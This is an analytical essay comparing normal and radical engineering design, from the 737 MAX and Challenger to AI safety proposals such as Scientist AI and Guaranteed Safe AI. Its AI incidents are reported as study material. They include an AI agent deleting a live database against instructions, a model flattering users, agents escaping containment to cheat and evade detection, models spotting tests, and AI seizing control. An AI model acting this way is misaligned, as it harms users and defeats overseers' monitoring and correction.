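A lot could depend on a single assumption, such as Boeing's that pilots would react within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted in that time would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought manageable. The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know that a failure is coming. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

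The review's omission of the sensor offers the more general lesson. The rules for modified aircraft required a review of each change and of anything the change *affected*. MCAS depended completely on the sensor but did not affect it, so the sensor fell outside the review. The reviewers recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule. They also found that the guidance on when a modified airplane needs an entirely new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or the crew's role as substantial.

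One could blame the crashes on management instead of normal design. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, blamed commercial pressure and weak oversight as well as technical mistakes. They found that in 2013 Boeing tried to keep MCAS from being defined as a new function, to avoid extra cost, certification work and pilot training. Engineers also raised concerns about the single sensor in 2015.

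All this is true, and the same pressures could ruin a radical design. But when regulators make approval easier for familiar designs, companies have a reason to call their designs familiar. AI developers would have the same incentive if regulators favored normal design, so someone other than the developer would have to decide what counts as a small change.

### Two other meanings of "normal"

Two sociologists used the word "normal" in well-known accounts of accidents, and neither meant what Vincenti did.

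Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed by rubber O-rings, and their designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. Hot gas damaged an O-ring on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, found that the seal had held with some margin, and decided to accept a little erosion. When later flights showed worse damage, they raised the limit by the same reasoning. On January 28, 1986, NASA launched Challenger in air about 15°F colder than at any earlier launch, and a joint failed, killing the seven people aboard.

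"Normal" here means what an organization has learned to accept. The engineers Vaughan studied mostly followed their procedures, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the last one. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but by the earlier calculation for clean records, that shows only that the failure rate was below about 12%.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems will eventually have an accident that no single fault explains. These systems combine *interactive complexity*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody expects, with *tight coupling*, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because the system's structure makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve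 stuck open, a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, and operators who thought the reactor had too much water cut back the emergency cooling.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because it gives no accident rate. Commercial aviation is complex and tightly coupled, yet extraordinarily safe. A regulator can't use the theory to tell whether to expect an accident next year or in a thousand years. The theory is more useful to a designer, who can often loosen the coupling, for instance by making a system wait before it does something irreversible.

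### When a bigger model makes an old assumption false

None of these writers had today's AI in mind, but the failure mechanisms they describe apply to it fairly well. Scaling laws forecast average error and leave out most of what might go wrong, so they make it look safe to extend an AI design, much as the static calculation did for the bridge design at Tacoma.

Consider an agent that makes a harmful mistake in one action out of a thousand. In a chat window, where each answer is one action and a person reads it, this may be a nuisance. If the same agent takes a thousand actions on its own, the chance of at least one such mistake is

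$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

This shows why an error rate that was acceptable in the old product needs to be reassessed in the new one. It is not a forecast, because developers reduce the error rate as they lengthen the tasks, and agents catch some of their own mistakes.

Safety testing may already have a problem of this kind. Testers could once assume that a model would not notice it was being tested, but frontier models now often suspect that they are. Nobody has shown that this caused an accident, but an assumption that hardly mattered with weaker models now affects how much testers can conclude from the results.

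A routine update can also enlarge a minor fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its other measurements were good. It released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

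The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argued that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of good security. Developers don't always become complacent in this way. Anthropic, for example, raised its risk rating after the intrusions during its cybersecurity tests.

### New powers in a familiar product

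Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argued that giving an assistant more autonomy leaves more room for accidents from misunderstood instructions. They also criticized most evaluations for testing the model and paying too little attention to the people and systems around it. MCAS illustrates both points well, though they did not use it as an example. The software did what its designers specified, and the danger came from its new authority over the tail.

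Replit ran a popular website for writing and running code for years before adding an AI agent. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and told it to make no further changes. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

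That separation is standard practice in software engineering because human programmers also delete the wrong database. In the older product, leaving it out mostly exposed customers to their own mistakes. The omission became much more dangerous once the agent could issue commands, as with the 737's unchanged sensor.

### Many users, few models

The two box-girder bridges that fell in 1970 were on opposite sides of the world, but their designers had used similar methods, which did not allow properly for small imperfections in the steel plates. A widely shared design can therefore fail in many places for the same reason, and favoring normal design makes such sharing more likely.

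Companies that use AI often try to protect themselves by having a second model check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) tested whether models make mistakes independently, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

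Suppose two models each get 5% of such questions wrong, and a company accepts any answer on which they agree. If their errors were independent, the company would accept a wrong answer about once in 1,200 questions. If instead the second model fails on half the questions that defeat the first, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it happens once in 67. (The 5% and the half are only illustrations.)

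Different models can also rely on the same equipment to reach users. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for much of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's own report, describes the kind of sequence Perrow wrote about. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused duplicate entries in a file used to detect bots. The file then exceeded a size limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed across the network. A business that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once.

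When many users share a design, they find its faults sooner, and the developer can fix them for everyone. This works best for faults that are easy to notice. Users notice an outage within minutes, but a thousand hospitals could receive the same subtly wrong advice for months without noticing.

### Checking a claim that a change is incremental

The reviewers of the 737 MAX wanted regulators to presume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Applied literally to AI, this would make small repairs so expensive that developers might put off fixing security holes. The reviewers also said that the depth of the assessment should match the effect of the change. A reviewer can find out how deep to go by working through these checks:

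1. **Trace what the change depends on.** Include parts that nobody altered, such as a sensor, a database or a permission, and ask what happens if each one is wrong.
2. **Look for quantities outside past experience.** These might be the length of a task, the number of users or the size of the model. Ask what engineers used to ignore because it was small.
3. **List what the system can now do before a person can stop it.** A new permission is a new function even if the model's weights are the same.
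4. **Find the evidence for assumptions about people.** Test them on ordinary users who are busy and don't expect a failure.
5. **Compare versions.** The safety assessment should describe the system that the company will actually release, including late changes and all the changes together.
6. **Read the old warnings.** For each known fault that the developer accepted, ask for a reason other than that nothing bad has happened yet.
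7. **Ask who else would fail at the same moment,** and whether the backup relies on the same model or supplier.
8. **Find out who chose the word "incremental"** and what a different answer would have cost them.

Suppose an assistant drafts emails for a clerk to send, and its developer now wants it to send them itself. The model is the same, and the new code might be ten lines long. The change fails the third check because the clerk was the safeguard against an email going to the wrong patient. The reviewer should treat the sending function as a new design and ask for evidence about it, but accept most of the old evidence about how well the assistant writes. If the developer adds a ten-minute delay in which the clerk can cancel a message, the reviewer should ask how often busy clerks cancel messages in practice.

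## When a radical change of design may be safer

Those checks make sense only if the underlying design is worth extending, and some AI researchers think today's frontier design isn't. They argue that nobody can make a large trained network understandable enough to be safe, so each improvement produces a more powerful system with the same flaw. On this view, safe AI requires a different operational principle, and favoring normal design increases the danger.

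### The case against today's design

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticized) made a version of this argument in 2023. In most fields, engineers have to understand a machine better before they can make it more capable, but AI developers can instead enlarge the network and its training data. Soares expected that the fastest way to build more capable systems would continue to reveal little about how they work.

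He did not use Constant's terms, but his argument can be restated as a presumptive anomaly with three premises:

1. Developers increase models' abilities faster than anyone learns to explain them.
2. More capable models can do more harm when they fail, so they need stronger assurance, which testing alone can't provide.
3. The cause lies in how the models work, so developers can't remove it by fixing one failure at a time.

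The first premise has held up well so far. Even the better interpretability results explain only single behaviors, usually in models well behind the frontier. The second premise follows from the arithmetic of records without failures. The third matters most, because if it is false, developers could keep the design and repair it. It also has the weakest evidence of the three.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that would support the case for a radical change of design. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training then rewards its answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Both could produce goal-directed behavior that no designer specified.

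Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds that agents have accessed government systems. These are functional failures in Constant's sense, but they don't show that the design is to blame. If companies ran ten times as many agents and had five times as many incidents, the failure rate per agent would have halved.

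A laboratory could test the third premise more directly by training two models to the same level of ability, rewarding only one of them for the outcomes of its actions, and counting how often each deceives its users. If the gap in deception rates grew with the size of the models and returned after each round of safety training, the flaw would seem to be part of the design. If safety training made deception rarer in each generation, even in tests the models didn't recognize as tests, that would be evidence against the premise. Newer models have behaved better in tests than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, so those results don't settle the question.

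Whittle had a stronger case. He could use established aerodynamics to estimate where propellers would stop working well, whereas nobody can calculate the level of ability at which today's AI design becomes too dangerous. (Van Gorp and Van de Poel's warrant for radical design, inadequate rules, is a separate one. The complaint here is about the device.)

Soares did not recommend a safer kind of AI either. He thought that anyone who figured out how models work would find ways to make them more capable before learning how to control them. He wanted the world to stop and look for another route to the same benefits, such as copying human minds into computers. Other researchers have proposed new designs.

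### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a system called Scientist AI, in which a world model generates theories that explain the data and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system has no goals of its own. A researcher could ask how likely a drug is to work, and the system's training would not have favored any answer based on what the researcher might do next.

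LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build it. In the 2026 version, the system would work like this:

1. Software labels the data by source. "Red is the best color" becomes a record that a particular person said so. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs enter as facts.
2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. When a text makes a claim, training also asks for the probability of the claim itself, so the Predictor has to explain why people say things and can't simply imitate them.
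3. For harder questions, an Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and the system averages over several sets of them.
4. Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

Training must also not depend on what happens after a prediction is released, a property that Bengio and his coauthors call *consequence invariance*. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that makes it fail. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true, they would reward the Predictor for causing the failure. The Predictor therefore learns only from a fixed set of past data, though it can still predict how its own forecast would affect the bank.

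The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds about 2.3. A limit on each answer does not limit the total, however. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would be multiplied by

$$e^{1000 \times 0.01} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

and a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that anyone who deploys the system must deal with it.

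Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To find $R$, sort randomly initialized Predictors into groups with about the same training loss, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. The authors expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm happens. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

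$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They call this an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but assuming it makes an enormous difference. If one Predictor in 1,000 had a single wrong idea of how distressed people write, and that idea caused all 10,000 errors, $R$ would be at least 0.001. In practice, neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly. Experiments could show that $R$ is too large, but they could not by themselves show that it is small.

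The theorem also leaves out human misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, and agents that people build on top of the Predictor, as they could with Drexler's services.

By late 2026 the theory was much further along than the system itself. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the labeling software but no finished algorithm. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product, though its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

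### Guaranteed Safe AI

Advocates of *Guaranteed Safe AI* want a mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated limits. The approach has three parts. Suppose, for example, that an AI controls an insulin pump.

- The world model is a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar.
- The safety specification is a precise requirement, such as that blood sugar must not fall below a certain level.
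- The verifier checks a proof that, in the world model, the AI's doses break the requirement with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$.

The AI can remain opaque because people rely on the proof and on a verifier simple enough to check. This approach needs a world model exact enough to prove things about, whereas Scientist AI uses a learned one that answers questions about almost anything.

A proof about a model is only as good as the model. If $\delta$ is the chance that the world differs from the model in a way that matters, then

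$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

Suppose the proof puts $\varepsilon$ at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the equations leave out something important, such as the effect of a fever. The overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof will not lower it. Accurate predictions don't remove this worry either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, since an error in observation, memory or planning can still lead to an unsafe decision.

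A second difficulty is getting the specification right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when software translates plain language into formal requirements, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A flawless proof of the wrong requirement would give false confidence. The survey also describes a study of agents that carried out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. For example, an agent might charge a customer and then be stopped from issuing the ticket. Only monitoring during use had reached commercial products, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

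*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites some encouraging results. In some research, systems learned world models with a measurable error, and in other work, a system improved its behavior with a safety guarantee. An engineer could use the measured error to quantify at least part of $\delta$.

The largest attempt to build the whole design, the Safeguarded AI program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), changed direction in 2025. In June, ARIA offered £18 million for one team to lead the program's machine-learning work, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). Five months later, the program's director said in ARIA (2025) that the agency had stopped selecting a team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier models.

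The program now focuses on tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and other products. To show what agents can already do, it cites Claude Opus 4.6's rewrite of a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

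This plan is less radical and more practical. An opaque frontier model writes the program and the proof, and a conventional checker accepts or rejects them, so engineers don't have to trust the model. But like the proofs Aguirre hopes for, it works only for what someone can specify exactly.

### Cognitive software

Conjecture, an AI company in London, wants to keep using language models, but for much less of the work. Its plan from late 2024 treats AI as a software engineering problem. Developers would write as much of the system as possible in readable code and use a neural network only for the parts that nobody can program.

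One of its inspirations was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs for tasks such as making a chest, stored the ones that worked, and used them in later programs. GPT-4 never moved the character directly. People could read, test and delete what Voyager learned, which they can't do with a weight in a network.

A system made of readable parts can still be disorganized. Alongside sensible programs, Voyager had written near-duplicates, such as one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Conjecture therefore planned a programming language with better ways to manage such parts, including a command that tries a step and restores the program's earlier state if the step fails. The later stages, which were more speculative, included a language model trained on patterns of reasoning but not on facts, so that developers could add facts one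 at a time and see what the model learned from each.

When Conjecture published the plan, it had released a platform for running such programs and an early version of the language, but it could not afford to train the model. The approach also has a basic weakness in that each call to a network leaves some of the work unexplained. If a program had 500 clear lines of code and one that used a model to pick which patient needs a doctor first, nearly all the danger would be in that one line.

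### All three are radical designs

Each proposal keeps some familiar parts, but none has a normal configuration with a record behind it:

| Proposal | What would make it safe | What existed by late 2026 | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A predictor with no stake in outcomes | A detailed theory, with core components in development | That it can compete with frontier models, or that $C \times R$ is small |
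| Guaranteed Safe AI | A proof about a model of the world | Results on limited problems, and monitoring tools | That it works for open-ended tasks |
| Cognitive software | Readable code with small learned parts | A platform and an early language, released by the end of 2024 | That the learned parts can stay small as the work gets harder |

In Vincenti's terms, their builders have no presumption of success. A convincing argument that frontier models are dangerous would be a reason to look for a replacement, but it would not show that any of these is the right one.

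### Will many ordinary safeguards be enough?

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues that safety will come from many imperfect layers, including training, monitoring and the investigation of suspicious use, rather than from a single brilliant idea. He wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety. He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubts that a method that shows no sign of working today will work later. His position is close to a defense of normal design, though he doesn't use the term.

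Barak also rejects the premise that people must understand a system to make it safe. Society keeps companies and complicated software within limits by holding them to specifications and contracts. He suspects that the real workings of an AI system are messy, so any description simple enough for people to follow would be too inaccurate to rely on. Advocates of Scientist AI assume instead that compact causal explanations will usually account for the data best, and that a system can state them in ordinary language. If Barak is right that these workings are messy, a system that has to explain itself will be either less capable or less honest than it looks.

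Barak's own comparison with aviation suggests that relying on layers could take too long. Deaths per passenger-kilometer took about 50 years to fall a hundredfold, and Barak says AI developers don't have 50 years. He also says nobody yet knows how to make a model follow its specification as reliably as high-stakes uses require. Layers that share a weakness can also fail together, which could happen when one frontier model monitors another.

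### Competence and time

A safer design has to be good at its job, or people won't use it. This is demanding even for a guardrail. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block about 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, and a company would soon switch it off. To bring that down to ten, the guardrail could wrongly block only 0.01% of harmless actions. It would also have to understand what the agent is doing, so its capabilities can't fall far behind the frontier. Bengio and his coauthors' claims about accuracy mostly concern what happens with unlimited data and computing power.

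Time may be an even bigger problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. LawZero plans to show its first products that same year. Adoption takes time too. Barak points out that researchers knew of weaknesses in the cryptographic function MD5 in 1996, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

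If the forecast is right, frontier models will probably become far more capable before any alternative replaces them. Add-on guardrails and proof tools would then be more useful in the short run than a complete replacement. Today's design would still be no safer, and a deliberate slowdown would give the alternatives more time.

### How to try a radical design

Engineers usually try a radical design at a small scale first, where failure does little harm. Before Stephenson built his bridge over the Menai Strait, his team made a one-sixth scale model of its iron tube and loaded it until it broke, which damaged some iron but put no train at risk. They then strengthened the part that had failed and loaded the model again.

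They also had a rule for what changes with size. A tube's weight grows with the cube of its length, while the area of metal that carries the load grows with the square. A bridge six times as long as its model therefore has six times the stress from its own weight, and engineers can allow for that. AI developers have no such rule for dangerous behavior, so they need more steps between the model and the bridge. For a guardrail like LawZero's, the trial could go like this:

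1. Train many small Predictors and search each one for dangerous behavior. If 300 independent runs produce none, and the searchers would have recognized one, fewer than 1% of such runs are dangerous at that size.
2. Let the guardrail score a working agent's actions without blocking any, and compare its scores with what happened.
3. Let it block actions but never approve one that another safeguard has rejected. Most mistakes then cost only a delay.
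4. Give it more important work once it has a record, and keep the old system ready to take over.

The third step limits the damage only if the company keeps its other safeguards, and it will be tempted to drop them once the guardrail seems to work. Blocking an action can also do harm, such as when a guardrail stops an agent from ordering an urgent blood test for a patient, so the trial should begin where doing nothing is safe.

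### Failures that nobody can undo

Small trials work because engineers can learn from a failure and try again. Soares objects that they can't do this with an AI powerful enough to take control. If you made a man the pretend dictator of a town and watched him closely, you would not learn much about what he would do with a real army. In the same way, an AI that behaves well when it can't seize power may behave differently when it can, and engineers could be unable to try again if it fails that first real test.

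A long clean record can't answer this objection. Suppose a system does $N$ tasks a year and has gone $y$ years without such a failure. By the $3/n$ rule, the upper bound on the chance of one in the next year is about

$$N \times \frac{3}{N y} = \frac{3}{y}$$

Showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take 300 years of failure-free use, however many tasks the system performs each year.

People disagree about how many AI failures would be irreversible. Barak thinks humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals, and compares such an AI to Kim Jong Un, who has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. The comparison is reassuring only if others stay strong enough to contain the AI, and they might not if everyone depends on copies of the same model. Some failures are irreversible simply because a developer can't take back a model's published weights once people have downloaded them.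 The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats weak safeguards for irreversible release as one of the gaps in current regulation. Publishing a Scientist AI's weights would carry this risk too, since anyone who had them could remove the guardrail and build an agent around the Predictor.

The objection applies just as much to the next frontier model as to a radical design, so it doesn't favor either, but it does limit how both should be used. Developers can try either kind of system where people can switch it off and repair the damage. Anywhere else, they would need to explain why the system won't fail, and they can't do that for a normal design whose learned workings are opaque. This is the best reason to fund research on the radical alternatives now, before anyone knows whether they work. Until researchers can give that explanation for one of them, no AI system should have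 the power to do something that people can't undo.

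## What the choice costs in competition

A developer that waits until somebody can explain its system may lose customers to one that doesn't wait. Some companies in other industries that faced much the same problem lost by being too bold, and others by being too cautious.

### The Comet and the 707

De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner in service, began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It was much faster than any piston-engined rival, and for a while de Havilland had the market for jet airliners to itself. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people aboard, and the British government withdrew the airplane's certificate.

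Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because repeated loading had cracked the metal at the corner of an opening. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for this, and it had survived more than 16,000 cycles. But engineers had already put that section through a strength test at well above normal pressure, which stretched the metal slightly at its weakest points and made it last far longer than the cabins that passengers flew in.

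A redesigned Comet carried the first paying jet passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the Boeing 707 did, but by then being first hardly mattered. The 707 held roughly twice as many people, and Boeing sold several times as many airplanes.

The accidents were one reason among several. Engines had improved during the four-year delay, and military orders for a related tanker helped Boeing pay for its factory. Boeing also knew more at the start. It had already built jet bombers with swept wings and engines hung in pods, a configuration that became normal for airliners, and it could learn from the Comet investigators' published findings without having suffered the accidents itself.

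Curtiss-Wright, one of the two big American makers of aircraft engines in the Second World War, had the opposite problem. Its best postwar product was a piston engine with turbines that recovered energy from the exhaust and fed it back to the shaft. This was excellent normal design and sold well for long-range airliners in the 1950s. When airlines switched to jets, Curtiss-Wright had no successful jet engine of its own. Its rival Pratt & Whitney had also specialized in piston engines, but in the late 1940s it built a Rolls-Royce jet under license and then developed a better one, which powered the first 707s.

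In both cases, the company that did best was a close follower that let another company take the first risks and then moved quickly. But Boeing carried its first jet passengers six years after the Comet did, while a follower in AI may have only a few months.

### When one design wins the market

William Abernathy and James Utterback described a pattern behind such histories in their 1978 article *Patterns of Industrial Innovation*. Early in an industry's life, companies compete with very different products. Eventually one arrangement, the *dominant design*, wins most of the market, and companies then compete mainly on cost and small improvements. Their example from aviation is the Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s. They saw no major innovation in commercial aircraft between the DC-3 and the jets, but refinements cut the cost of carrying a passenger one mile by another half.

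Many companies do not survive the change. Utterback and Fernando Suárez later found that the number of American car makers peaked at 75 in 1923, around the time closed steel bodies arrived, and then fell steeply. This is consistent with Jackson, who dates normal automobile design to the 1920s.

If this pattern holds for AI, a company that sticks to normal design loses little ground once a dominant design exists, because its rivals are mostly refining that design too. The transformer looks like a dominant design. But a design becomes dominant by succeeding in the market, which can happen before engineers can explain how it works, as it has with frontier models. Training methods are also still changing, and a company that had refused to adopt reasoning training after 2024 would have fallen far behind.

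### What nuclear power says about standard designs

Nuclear engineers have long hoped that building the same reactor repeatedly would make it cheaper, but the evidence is mixed. France built the most standardized large fleet in the world, but Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that its construction costs per unit of capacity rose as the program went on. In 2015 Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel analyzed French and American reactors together and found that experience lowered costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. Building fewer designs at a time also shortened construction, which saved money, while technical innovation raised costs.

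So standardization can help, but experience does not spread automatically through an industry. Standardization also exposes plants that share a design to the same faults. In late 2021 the French utility EDF found cracks in the pipes of one reactor and had to shut down others of related designs to inspect them. Partly for this reason, its nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than 30 years.

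A standard design may also be the wrong one. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that these *light-water* reactors won largely because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. When utilities began to buy reactors, light water had a long head start, and other types, which might have been better, could not catch up.

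A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a better type would cost 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of either by 10%. After eight light-water plants, the next buyer compares

$$100 \times 0.9^3 \approx 73 \quad\text{with}\quad 90$$

and sensibly orders light water. The better type would match that price at its fourth plant, but no single buyer wants to pay for the first three.

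Few countries tried the alternatives to light water on a large scale, so it is hard to prove that light water was worse. Britain built a fleet of advanced gas-cooled reactors, with long delays and high costs, but it gave the work to competing groups with different designs and so gained little from repetition. American light-water plants also became more expensive over time, so falling costs cannot fully explain light water's dominance. Suppliers' and regulators' familiarity with the design may have mattered as much.

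In AI, a preference for normal design could protect today's frontier models from safer replacements. If hospitals and governments bought only systems with long track records, developers of something like Scientist AI could never build a track record. They can avoid this by paying for small trials of new designs, the equivalent of those first three plants.

### A lead of three months

Delay hurts an AI company more when its rivals are close. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. He put the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The gap varies by subject; in October, Epoch AI had estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

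The gap between open-weight models and the frontier may also be growing. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. If both trends continued, the open models would fall a little over two months further behind each year.

A company with a lead like this can spend roughly that much time on caution before a competitor has an equally capable product. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has said it will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead if competitors keep their pace. But competitors learn a good deal from the leader's products, so they could slow down when those products stop improving.

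The leaders also face competition from cheaper models. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November 2026. Meta's larger Muse Wonder scored 44 but cost about 50 times as much per task.

### What buyers can see

Whether the cheaper model is a bargain depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the expensive model charges $1 a task and the cheap one 2 cents. The cheap one is the better buy as long as

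$$\text{extra failures per task} < \frac{\text{saving per task}}{\text{cost of a failure}}$$

If a clerk can correct a mistake for $5, the cheaper model can fail on almost 20 more tasks per hundred and still save money, but if a mistake costs $10,000, one extra failure in about 10,000 tasks cancels the saving.

Buyers can easily see a model's price and benchmark score, but not a difference of one failure in 10,000. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000. A hospital might gladly pay for reliability and still choose the model with the higher benchmark score because it has no better way to compare them. Developers then earn less from improving reliability than its value to customers would justify.

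There is little direct evidence on what buyers would pay for reliability if they could see it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute offers some indirect evidence, from a list they had compiled of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers. The two think safety is a major reason, because nobody can anticipate everything that might go wrong with a complex model. Cost and a shortage of data could also be part of the reason, but these buyers have at least shown that they will keep a normal design for decades when mistakes are serious.

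The fortunes of AI companies are weaker evidence. Karpf, a critic of industry self-regulation, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Anthropic advertises its caution, but it also had some of the most capable models, so we can't tell from its sales which of the two customers were paying for. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay and called for limits on the whole industry. Investors may have liked the caution, or the prospect of a law that would slow its competitors.

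### Will AI spread slowly anyway?

If important institutions adopt AI slowly, a developer loses less by waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through the same kind of feedback that taught a program to play chess in hours, because engineers couldn't let a car learn by crashing. They use the term *capability-reliability gap* for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. Organizations also have to change before a new technology raises productivity. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

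AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can use a chatbot in the meantime. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

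Both sides can be right about their own examples. Asking a chatbot whether a treatment plan has an obvious flaw is a much smaller commitment than letting software choose the treatment, and a survey that counts users doesn't measure how much they rely on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for no more than 3.5% of working hours. Those hours have certainly grown since. Still, the reply shows a weakness in any policy that relies on institutional buyers, because a hospital's purchasing committee can insist on a normal design while half its staff consult a radical one on their phones.

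The two camps have moved somewhat closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and consider the prospect of AI systems that improve AI worth studying. They still expect the speed at which people and organizations change to limit AI's effects more than the technology does. They also want a broad set of defenses, including a society that can withstand failures, rather than relying on well-behaved models alone.

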